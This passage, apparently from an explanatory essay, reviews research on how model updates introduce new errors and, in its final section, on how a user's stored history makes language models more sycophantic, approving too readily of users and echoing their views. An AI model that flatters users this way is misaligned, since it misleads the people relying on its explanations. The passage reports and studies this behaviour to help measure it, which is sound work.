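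Bansal and colleagues tested this with people who played 150 rounds of the game. For some players, an update after 75 rounds raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. The update was either compatible, meaning that Marvin made fewer errors of the same kind, or incompatible, meaning that it made errors of a new kind. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, after a compatible update it might be wrong only about small blue squares. Players with the compatible update did better than players whose Marvin never changed. Those with the incompatible update did worse because they had to learn the pattern of errors again. They had only 75 rounds to do so, and the more accurate system might have made up for this over a longer game.

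Ordinary training does nothing to prevent such errors. The researchers trained simple prediction systems on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. Accuracy improved every time, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. They then changed what training penalises:

total penalty = L + λD

L is the usual penalty for errors, D is the same penalty counted only on examples the old system got right, and λ sets how much those examples matter. A moderate λ made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy. Beyond a certain point, increasing compatibility further made the system less accurate.

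Updates to language models also create new errors. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that in some updates to models of that time, correct answers became wrong at rates above 60%. This happened more when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Additional training reduced these errors.

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so one wrong answer does not prove that an update made it worse. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each, and counted a question as changed only if the difference was too large to be noise.

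| Update | Overall accuracy | Questions it got reliably better at | Questions it got reliably worse at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 37.0% to 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 44.9% to 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% |

The small overall gains were the net result of much larger changes in both directions, although chance could explain the number of questions on which Qwen got worse. Among the questions whose results could show a change, Llama got worse in physics and Qwen got worse in law. A lawyer who switched to the new Qwen because of its higher score might have found it less reliable for her work.

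A product could in principle warn users about answers that an update has probably spoiled. In one example from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), an old model correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. The researchers compared possible warning signs, such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had shifted from the old model's, and found that the best sign varied with the task and the update. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was a good guide only if the researchers already knew that the old answer had been right. Without that knowledge, which nobody has in ordinary use, confidence was only a little better than chance. Sending the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model gave a clear net gain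 in only one of the three cases they highlight.

The studies by Cacioli and by Sheng and Lu used small models that anyone can download, and neither involved users. They show that updates to language models introduce new errors, but not how much these errors disrupt people's work. Bansal and colleagues' score also works only when answers are clearly right or wrong. A more useful version for the analyst might count the habitual requests that the old model carried out as she intended, and how many of those the new model still does. For example, a new model given the same stored note could take "the usual way" to include a summary she never asked for.

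### Agreement that grows with history

An assistant with months of a user's history may also become more likely to agree with her, which is easy to mistake for better understanding. Suppose the analyst has often said that rain keeps visitors away. One week it rains, the trains are on strike, and visitor numbers fall. An assistant that understands her will expect her to blame the rain and will point out the strike, while one that has only learned to agree will write that rain caused the drop. She may feel equally well understood either way, and may prefer the report that blames the rain.

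In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user's history makes models more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. They collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and compared models' replies with and without this history. They measured how often models too readily approved of what a user had done and how far the replies reflected the user's point of view.

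Approval tended to increase when models had the history, though not equally in all models. A short profile of the user, similar to what memory products store, had the largest effect, raising approval by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Llama 4 Scout, approval rose by 15% even when the history was artificial and not from the user, so that increase can't have come from knowing the person better. Models reflected a user's point of view more only when they could infer it from the conversations.

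The second result shows why understanding a user and flattering her are hard to separate in practice. A model needs a fairly accurate picture of someone's opinions before it can echo them, so better memory could improve both. All the models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Scores for following preferences can't reveal the problem. An assistant should follow the analyst's preference for a chart above the text, but it should check her belief about the rain. A better test would give the assistant the same visitor numbers, weather and train times with and without her history. Her history should change the layout of the report but not its explanation for the fall in visitors.
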